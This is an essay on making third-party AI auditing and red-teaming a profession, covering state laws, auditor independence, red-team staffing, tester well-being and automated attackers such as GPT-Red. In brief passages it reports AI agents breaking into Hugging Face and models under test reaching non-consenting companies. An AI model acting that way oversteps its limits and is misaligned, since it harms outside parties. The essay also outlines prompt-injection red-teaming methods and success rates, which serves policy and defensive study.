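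An annual audit is better suited to a company's practices, which change slowly, than to a model that changes every month. Incident reports may fill some of the gap. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). However, developers file these reports themselves, and only after something has gone wrong.

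Other states may copy the requirement. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the three states' laws are otherwise nearly identical, and that OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework as the basis for a national standard.

### Who may call themselves an auditor in California

California focuses more on auditors than on audits. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, including SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), which requires a state agency to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. Companies, non-profits, universities and individuals can apply. The agency must consider whether applicants have credible methods, enough technical experts and real independence from the companies they assess.

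The law doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. Under an early draft, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Dropping this rule removed a strong reason to seek certification, but it also removed the danger Brundage and colleagues warn about, that a company gets broad legal protection in exchange for a shallow audit.

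The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of auditors. From 2029, anyone who wants to sell or conduct an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must first register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Applicants have to list any certifications, describe their services in at most 500 words and explain their methods, but they don't have to pass an exam. The state also declares that registration is not an endorsement. Buyers will therefore learn more from the register about who an auditor is and where to complain than about how good the auditor is.

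AB 1405's rules on independence are more demanding. Auditors may not assess their own work, and they may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the client in the subject of that audit. They may not look for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking one for a year afterwards, but under the final version they can apply as soon as the audit ends.

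If licensed accountants follow their own profession's standards, the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and on the content of reports, and complaints about them go to the California Board of Accountancy for investigation. No other occupation gets the same exemption, which gives accountants an advantage in the competition for jurisdiction over auditing. An accountant's licence is good evidence of training in independence and record-keeping, but not of the ability to test a language model, so accounting firms will probably have to hire or subcontract people with that skill.

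### Promises to let evaluators in

Developers have also made voluntary promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to be embedded in AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could notice changes that an annual visitor would miss, so their work would be closer to the continuous oversight of AAL-3.

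Embedded evaluators could also become too close to the developers they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues describe how America's aviation regulator let Boeing employees act as its representatives. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of them reported undue pressure from managers. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX then killed 346 people. Embedded evaluators would work for someone other than the developer, which should help, but a developer that lets them in voluntarily can also ask them to leave.

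On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a company that picked an undemanding auditor would break a promise but not a law. It matters mainly as a sign that the largest developers now accept, at least in public, that outsiders should check their work.

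### Inspection by the state

Governments could do the checking themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that this testing has found problems that developers then fixed. At the end of 2025, most evaluators could only send a model queries and read its replies, but a few developers had begun to show government institutes internal documents and the model's written reasoning.

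State inspectors don't depend on a developer's fees, and they can work with classified information about weapons. Brundage and colleagues still prefer private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to match private salaries and keep up with new models, and that one body should not hold too much power over AI. The first argument is partly about funding. Boeing came to certify 96 per cent of the 737 MAX's parts itself as the regulator delegated more of its authority. That is at least as good an argument for a better-funded regulator as for private auditors.

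The two arrangements can coexist. Governments have the stronger claim to questions about weapons, where much of the evidence is classified, and private auditors could check ordinary claims about reliability and company procedure. A private profession would then have less work than its supporters expect and would lose some of the most important decisions.

### An attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. METR, an outside organization, investigated the failure and published its findings in August.

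METR's work was closer to a crash investigation than to an audit, because it started with a known accident and worked back to the causes. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but explaining the agents' behaviour required OpenAI's internal records, which METR has no legal power to seize. The case shows that an outside group can investigate a failure when the developer cooperates, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen at a company that wanted to hide a failure.

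Testers can cause accidents too. In 2026, during tests involving the firm Irregular, models mistakenly reached real companies that had not agreed to be tested.

A financial auditor's mistake may mislead investors, but an AI model under test can also break into the systems of people unconnected with the test. AI testers therefore owe a duty of care to strangers as well as to clients and readers. They need to confirm that the test environment is sealed before they start, watch the model while it runs and be able to stop it. Penetration testers have long agreed on which machines are off limits, but they could usually count on a human colleague to respect the list, and a model may not. California's SB 813 makes a start by listing cybersecurity lapses among the matters its agency must consider when deciding whether to suspend an organisation. Brundage and colleagues would make legal protection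 for testers depend on following good practice.

### Who pays, and who checks the auditors

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before the company's collapse exposed years of false accounts. SB 813 bans payments that depend on the audit's result, but this doesn't remove the incentive to please the client. Other fields treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees, and an AI audit firm with six equal clients would get nearly 17 per cent from each. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher threshold. They would rather find a way for someone other than the developer to pay, which they require at AAL-3. Until developers stop paying for their own audits, readers have good reason to discount a favourable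 one somewhat.

Audits can also turn into box-ticking. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, and its inspectors have repeatedly found audits that followed procedure but risked missing larger problems. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could fine auditors, revoke their accreditation and have a second team redo an audit to see whether it reached the same conclusion. They also want auditors to choose their own tests and keep them secret from the developer. California considered something similar. A draft of SB 813 analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee included a commission that would have written minimum and advanced standards for audits. The final law has no commission and leaves an existing agency to set criteria for auditors with the help of working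 groups.

Few people are available to do audits, and many of them own shares in AI companies. The plan would bar them from leading audits of companies they own shares in, but let them help if they disclose their holdings. It would also train university researchers, including graduate students. Independent laboratories for testing consumer products grew once enough manufacturers needed them, so the supply of auditors may also grow with demand.

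Demand could be the harder problem. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and the plan leaves out those that build products on them. If ten developers each bought a $1 million audit every year, the fees would pay for perhaps fifty specialists. Accountancy can be a large profession because many companies need their accounts audited. AI auditing would need much more expensive audits, or demand from banks, hospitals and other deployers, to become more than a small speciality inside larger firms.

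Auditors also lack a settled standard to apply. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI auditing has no universally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria. AB 1405 directs auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". AEF-1, an existing standard for AI evaluators, covers matters such as access, independence and disclosure, but it doesn't set a limit on how many successful prompt injections are acceptable.

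Auditors can begin without that answer. They can check whether a company ran the tests it described, reported the bad results as well as the good, and released the same model it tested. Financial auditing began in the nineteenth century, long before anyone created a board to inspect auditors. But an auditor who confirms that a model fails in 2 per cent of attempts has not judged whether that rate is safe, and a hospital may mistake the auditor's signature for a judgement that it is.

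## The prediction of in-house specialists, contract testers and automated testing

An auditor mostly checks tests that other people ran, and those people don't have to form a profession. A developer can put a hacker, a psychologist and a virologist on one team without any of them changing occupation. It can also pay contractors by the task to try to make its model fail, or train a second model to do this. Developers already use all three arrangements. If these remain the main ones, a lot of AI red-teaming will happen without any single occupation controlling it.

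### Microsoft's mixed team

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar started Microsoft's AI red team in 2018, according to Microsoft, or in 2019, according to what he told CSO Online. The running joke at the time was that everyone who did such work would fit on a 14-foot catamaran. The early team worked like a security team and mostly asked whether an outsider could read, alter or block something they shouldn't.

With language models, the team had more to worry about, including misinformation, manipulation and dangerous scientific knowledge. According to Microsoft, several of its groups combined to examine both security and harm to society, and added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist. In June 2026 Siva Kumar's team included a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist. According to Microsoft's account in SC Media, the members speak 17 languages between them, including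 Flemish and Telugu, and some never graduated from college.

The members of Microsoft's red team share an employer and a task but have no common training. The linguist's authority to judge that a reply is insulting in Telugu comes from knowing the language, while the bioweapons specialist's authority comes from biology. This mixture is probably good for the testing, but it means that nobody outside Microsoft could work out from the team's qualifications what an AI red-teamer is supposed to know.

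Even a team like this misses risks that take local knowledge to recognize. At a Microsoft event in July 2026, reported in SBS's *GPT 해킹 사건은 '라이트 형제' 순간…전세 사기에 AI 악용될 수도*, Siva Kumar gave the example of jeonse, a Korean arrangement in which a tenant gives the landlord a very large deposit instead of paying monthly rent. A jailbroken model might help someone commit fraud with such deposits, but a tester who had never heard of jeonse wouldn't think to test for this. Microsoft announced at the event that it would fund 18 university laboratories around the world, including one at KAIST in Korea, to supply this kind of knowledge. Microsoft concedes in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that no internal team can fully reproduce the expertise, languages and regional understanding that the work needs.

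Google describes its AI red team as closely aligned with its traditional red teams, and places its testing for abusive content in Trust & Safety, the department that deals with harmful material. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) presents the AI red team as part of the company's security work, and Fabian directs red-teaming there. A psychologist and a hacker who would be teammates at Microsoft might therefore work in different departments at Google. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and both companies can afford specialists whom most employers can't, so their teams are weak evidence of what an ordinary employer looks for.

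If mixed teams became the norm, employers would advertise for a linguist or a security engineer and teach the rest on the job. Pay would depend on each person's original occupation, so two people testing the same model might earn very different salaries. Someone who left would have a good reference, but the next employer couldn't easily interpret their job title. Microsoft's Pete Bryan expects every organisation that deploys AI to need some ability to test it, but he doesn't expect all of them to keep a specialised team. A regional bank, for example, may well pay an outside firm to test its chatbot rather than hire its own specialists.

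### Content moderation as a precedent

Social media companies faced a similar staffing problem when they found that somebody had to decide which posts to remove. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) warn that AI companies may repeat that history. All four work at Microsoft Research. They describe the paper as an essay based on earlier research, their own and other people's, and it reports no new empirical study.

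At first the platforms asked their own engineers and other employees to judge posts, under a rule known as "Feel bad? Take it down". These employees were not much like the platforms' users worldwide, and they often underestimated harms to women and minorities. Later the companies moved much of the work to vendors, often overseas, where moderators had less job security, worse conditions and few chances of promotion. Some moderators developed post-traumatic stress disorder and sued. The public learned little about this for years, partly because non-disclosure agreements kept moderators from discussing their conditions.

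Gillespie and colleagues see the same pattern starting in red-teaming. The categories of harm are nearly identical, from hate speech to self-harm, and companies again decide internally what counts as harmful. Permanent employees have job security, but they may not be free to refuse a red-teaming task or raise concerns publicly. Outside experts sometimes receive credits for using the model, or bragging rights, instead of money. IEEE Spectrum reports that developers tend to hire contractors and have them sign non-disclosure agreements.

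The comparison with content moderation probably exaggerates how many workers red-teaming will need. Moderators have to deal with whatever users post, so their workload grows with the platform. A red team's workload depends on how rare a failure the developer wants to find, rather than on how many people use the model. But the work may be worse in one respect, because red-teamers have to think of ways to produce vile material, while moderators only have to look at it. Gillespie and colleagues raise the possibility of moral injury, the distress people feel after acting against their own ethics, even when they did so for a good reason.

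*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) describes how differently companies treat the people who do this work. Companies employ or contract medical and security specialists for their knowledge. Outsourcing firms pay contractors by the hour or the task to work under set guidelines. Gig workers on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk are paid per task, and volunteers are unpaid. All of them may be called red-teamers, though a doctor who tests a model's medical advice has little in common professionally with someone paid to make it produce insults.

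If vendors did most of the testing, their recruiters would look for fluency in a language and a tolerance for disturbing material more than for a degree. Training would be a few hours on the guidelines. Workers might become very good at finding failures but would have trouble proving it to a new employer if a non-disclosure agreement covered everything they had found.

### What testing does to the testers

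Researchers have studied red-teamers' well-being much less than moderators'. Zhang, Milton and colleagues wrote in their 2024 proposal for an academic workshop, *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, that few if any researchers had studied red-teaming itself. Siva Kumar and Lama Ahmad, who led red-teaming efforts at OpenAI, were among the organisers, so the criticism came partly from practitioners. Gillespie and colleagues cite one study that found similar psychological difficulties among red-teamers, moderators and data labellers.

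A more detailed study comes from South Korea, where many people look down on graduates of universities outside the Seoul area. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of such universities to spend 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to express this prejudice. The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. They answered standard psychological questionnaires before and after the task.

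Their distress and negative feelings each rose by about one standard deviation of the individual changes, which psychologists count as a large effect. They became more conscious of the stigma, and their opinion of their group's standing fell. Their self-esteem as individuals did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend follow-up support. One of the five described a pounding heartbeat and had begun to accept the chatbot's insults instead of contesting them.

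Yet 14 of the 20 participants thought 45 minutes was too short and wanted to continue. Kim and colleagues also found that they drew on their own experience of discrimination to design attacks and felt empowered by protecting others like themselves. Employers therefore face a dilemma, because the people best able to recognise a subtle insult may also be those most hurt by it.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of attacking a chatbot from the effect of reading insults for 45 minutes. It also measured feelings straight after the task, so it doesn't show how long they lasted. The researchers had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, provided a meditation break and watched for distress. A contractor who does this work every day without those protections might fare worse, or might get used to it.

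How testers are paid also affects their safety. Each participant received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours (about $15 to $19 an hour) and could stop at any time without losing it. One participant stopped the task ten minutes early. A gig worker paid for each completed task would lose money by doing the same. Offering therapy may not be enough either. Organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event took it as a good sign that nobody had used the therapists on call, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that people may avoid therapists because of stigma or not realise they need one.

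### People against programs

Developers could spare people some of this by automating the work. *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* says that OpenAI relied mainly on people for its earliest red-teaming and later combined human and automated methods. Two comparisons from 2025 and 2026 suggest that programs now find many failures better than most people do, though neither comparison is fair.

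*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses records from Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges involving language models. When users automated some or all of their attempts at a challenge, they solved it 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent when they worked only by hand. But in some challenges that called for creative reasoning, successful manual users finished about five times faster.

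Users chose their own method, and those who can write an attack script are probably more skilled and determined than those who can't. Mulla and colleagues may have widened the gap further by initially labelling sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual and sessions of more than 1,000 as automated, because people who gave up quickly then mostly counted against the manual method. The researchers also work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible. Their figures show that people who automate do well, but not that automation would raise everyone else's success rate by 22 percentage points.

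OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) reports a much larger difference. It introduces GPT‑Red, a language model trained only to attack other models. OpenAI trained it against a group of defending models, rewarding the attacker when a prompt injection worked and the defenders when they resisted it and finished their own tasks. Each side had to improve as the other did. OpenAI then recreated a 2025 prompt injection contest with human testers. Against GPT‑5.1, GPT‑Red found a successful attack in 84 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for the human testers.

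OpenAI had not used these scenarios for training, which makes the result more impressive. But OpenAI ran the comparison itself and gave no figures for how many attempts each side made or what they cost. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why this matters. Entrants in open competitions range from experts to beginners, so an average over all of them understates what a skilled person can do. Automated attackers often make many times more attempts, but each attempt may cost far less. A fairer comparison would give both sides the same budget or number of hours.

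OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red's attacks, after which GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This figure may overstate the model's resistance to other attacks, because it was tested by the same attacker it had trained against. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate for single attacks on the same model was 3.1 per cent. The tests differ, but the gap is a good reason to keep other attackers, human or automated. GPT-Red is also weaker at attacks that develop over a conversation or use images. OpenAI still uses human testers, and sometimes has GPT-Red search for variations on an attack that a person invented.

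### What is left for people to judge

Security testing is also being automated, so automation doesn't separate AI red-teaming from security. IT Brew's *From early cloud to new AI, Microsoft's Hayete Gallot has handled hype* describes MDASH, a Microsoft system that uses several models to find flaws in software, and links AI to the discovery of 16 vulnerabilities in the company's May 2026 patches. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, about as good at finding such flaws as Anthropic's restricted Mythos.

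Automated attackers do best when a program can check whether they have succeeded. A fuzzer can detect a crash, and GPT-Red can learn from whether an agent uploaded a file it shouldn't have. Each of GPT-Red's training scenarios included a definition of a successful attack. Such a definition is much harder to write for a remark about someone's university. Kim's participants knew the stereotype from personal experience and still classed 14 of their 82 attempts as ambiguous. Automation may therefore first replace the testers whose work is closest to ordinary hacking, so that more of the remaining work is on fairness, which some security people would rather not do.

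Zhang, Suh and colleagues want companies to design automated tools around the people who remain. They make three arguments, drawing on content moderation for each:

- **Proficiency.** Platforms used automation to process posts faster, and moderators had to keep up without extra support. AI companies could instead use it to make testers more skilled, for instance by introducing new testers to disturbing material gradually or generating variations on an expert's prompt.
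- **Agency.** Filters meant to protect moderators sometimes flagged harmless posts, which gave the moderators more to review. Testers should be able to decide where a tool helps and where their own judgement is needed.
- **Adaptability.** Automated moderation removed pictures of breastfeeding and missed hate speech in Myanmar. A standard set of attacks may similarly fail to take account of local customs and politics.

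This is a persuasive case for involving people in decisions about harm, but it rests on analogy, predates GPT-Red and is less persuasive for prompt injection. It also isn't fully independent support for Gillespie and colleagues, since Suh and Mary Gray co-wrote both papers. Microsoft's red team went further after testing more than 100 products. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Won't Take This Job*, it maintained that machines can't replicate the human expertise, cultural awareness and emotional intelligence the work needs. Red-teamers have an interest in that conclusion, and models may get better at such judgements. Even then, someone would have to compare the models' judgements with those of people who know the subject.

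Microsoft has begun to automate some of a mixed team's work. Help Net Security describes its tool Clarity, which uses several AI "thinkers" to examine a planned product from different angles, including security and human factors, before engineers build it. This gives a small company some of the breadth of Microsoft's team, though presumably with less knowledge of subjects such as jeonse.

If testing were heavily automated, companies would hire engineers to build and run attacking models, and a few well-paid specialists to define failures and settle doubtful cases. Far fewer people would earn a living by writing prompts. Beginners would then have trouble gaining the experience needed to become specialists, unless employers paid for training that produced no immediate results.

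Like the owners of citation databases, AI developers could also gain authority over the field by owning its best tools. OpenAI, for example, sensibly keeps GPT-Red to itself so that criminals can't use it, but outside testers can't use it either.

### What an exam could certify

A certificate could help testers in any of these arrangements show their skills, but the work is too varied for one exam. A practical exam like the OSCP would suit prompt injection against agents. The examiner could set up a fake bank and check whether the candidate got the agent to move money.

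Chance would complicate the grading, because if an attack works one time in a hundred, one candidate may pass and another fail with the same method. Examiners could instead give candidates 400 tries against a model and have them estimate how often it fails and how uncertain that estimate is. They could then compare the answers with the results of a much larger test of their own. Such an exam would cover the statistics that testers need, and it would be hard to pass by memorising jailbreaks.

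No similar exam could cover both virology and Korean rental fraud. Employers would probably keep relying on doctorates and professional experience for virology, and on local knowledge for rental fraud. Kim's participants were qualified mainly by their own experience of the prejudice, which can't be taught. A certificate is therefore most practical for attacks whose success is easy to check. These are also the attacks that models like GPT-Red are learning to carry out more cheaply.
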